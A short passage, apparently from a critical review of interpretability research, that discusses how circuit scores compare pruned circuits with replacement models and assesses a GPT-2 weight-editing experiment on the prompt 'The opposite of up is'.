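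The circuit scores in the same work compare each pruned circuit with the unpruned replacement it came from, so Šekrst and Geld's objection applies to them too. In one experiment, with the prompt "The opposite of up is", Yan and colleagues instead edited the original GPT-2 matrix, using the direction that one unit reads. The model's preference for "down" over "left" rose slightly, while its predictions on seven unrelated prompts barely changed. However, they used the two answer words to choose the direction that the edit writes, so the result supports their account of when the unit is active, but not their account of what it contributes to the output.
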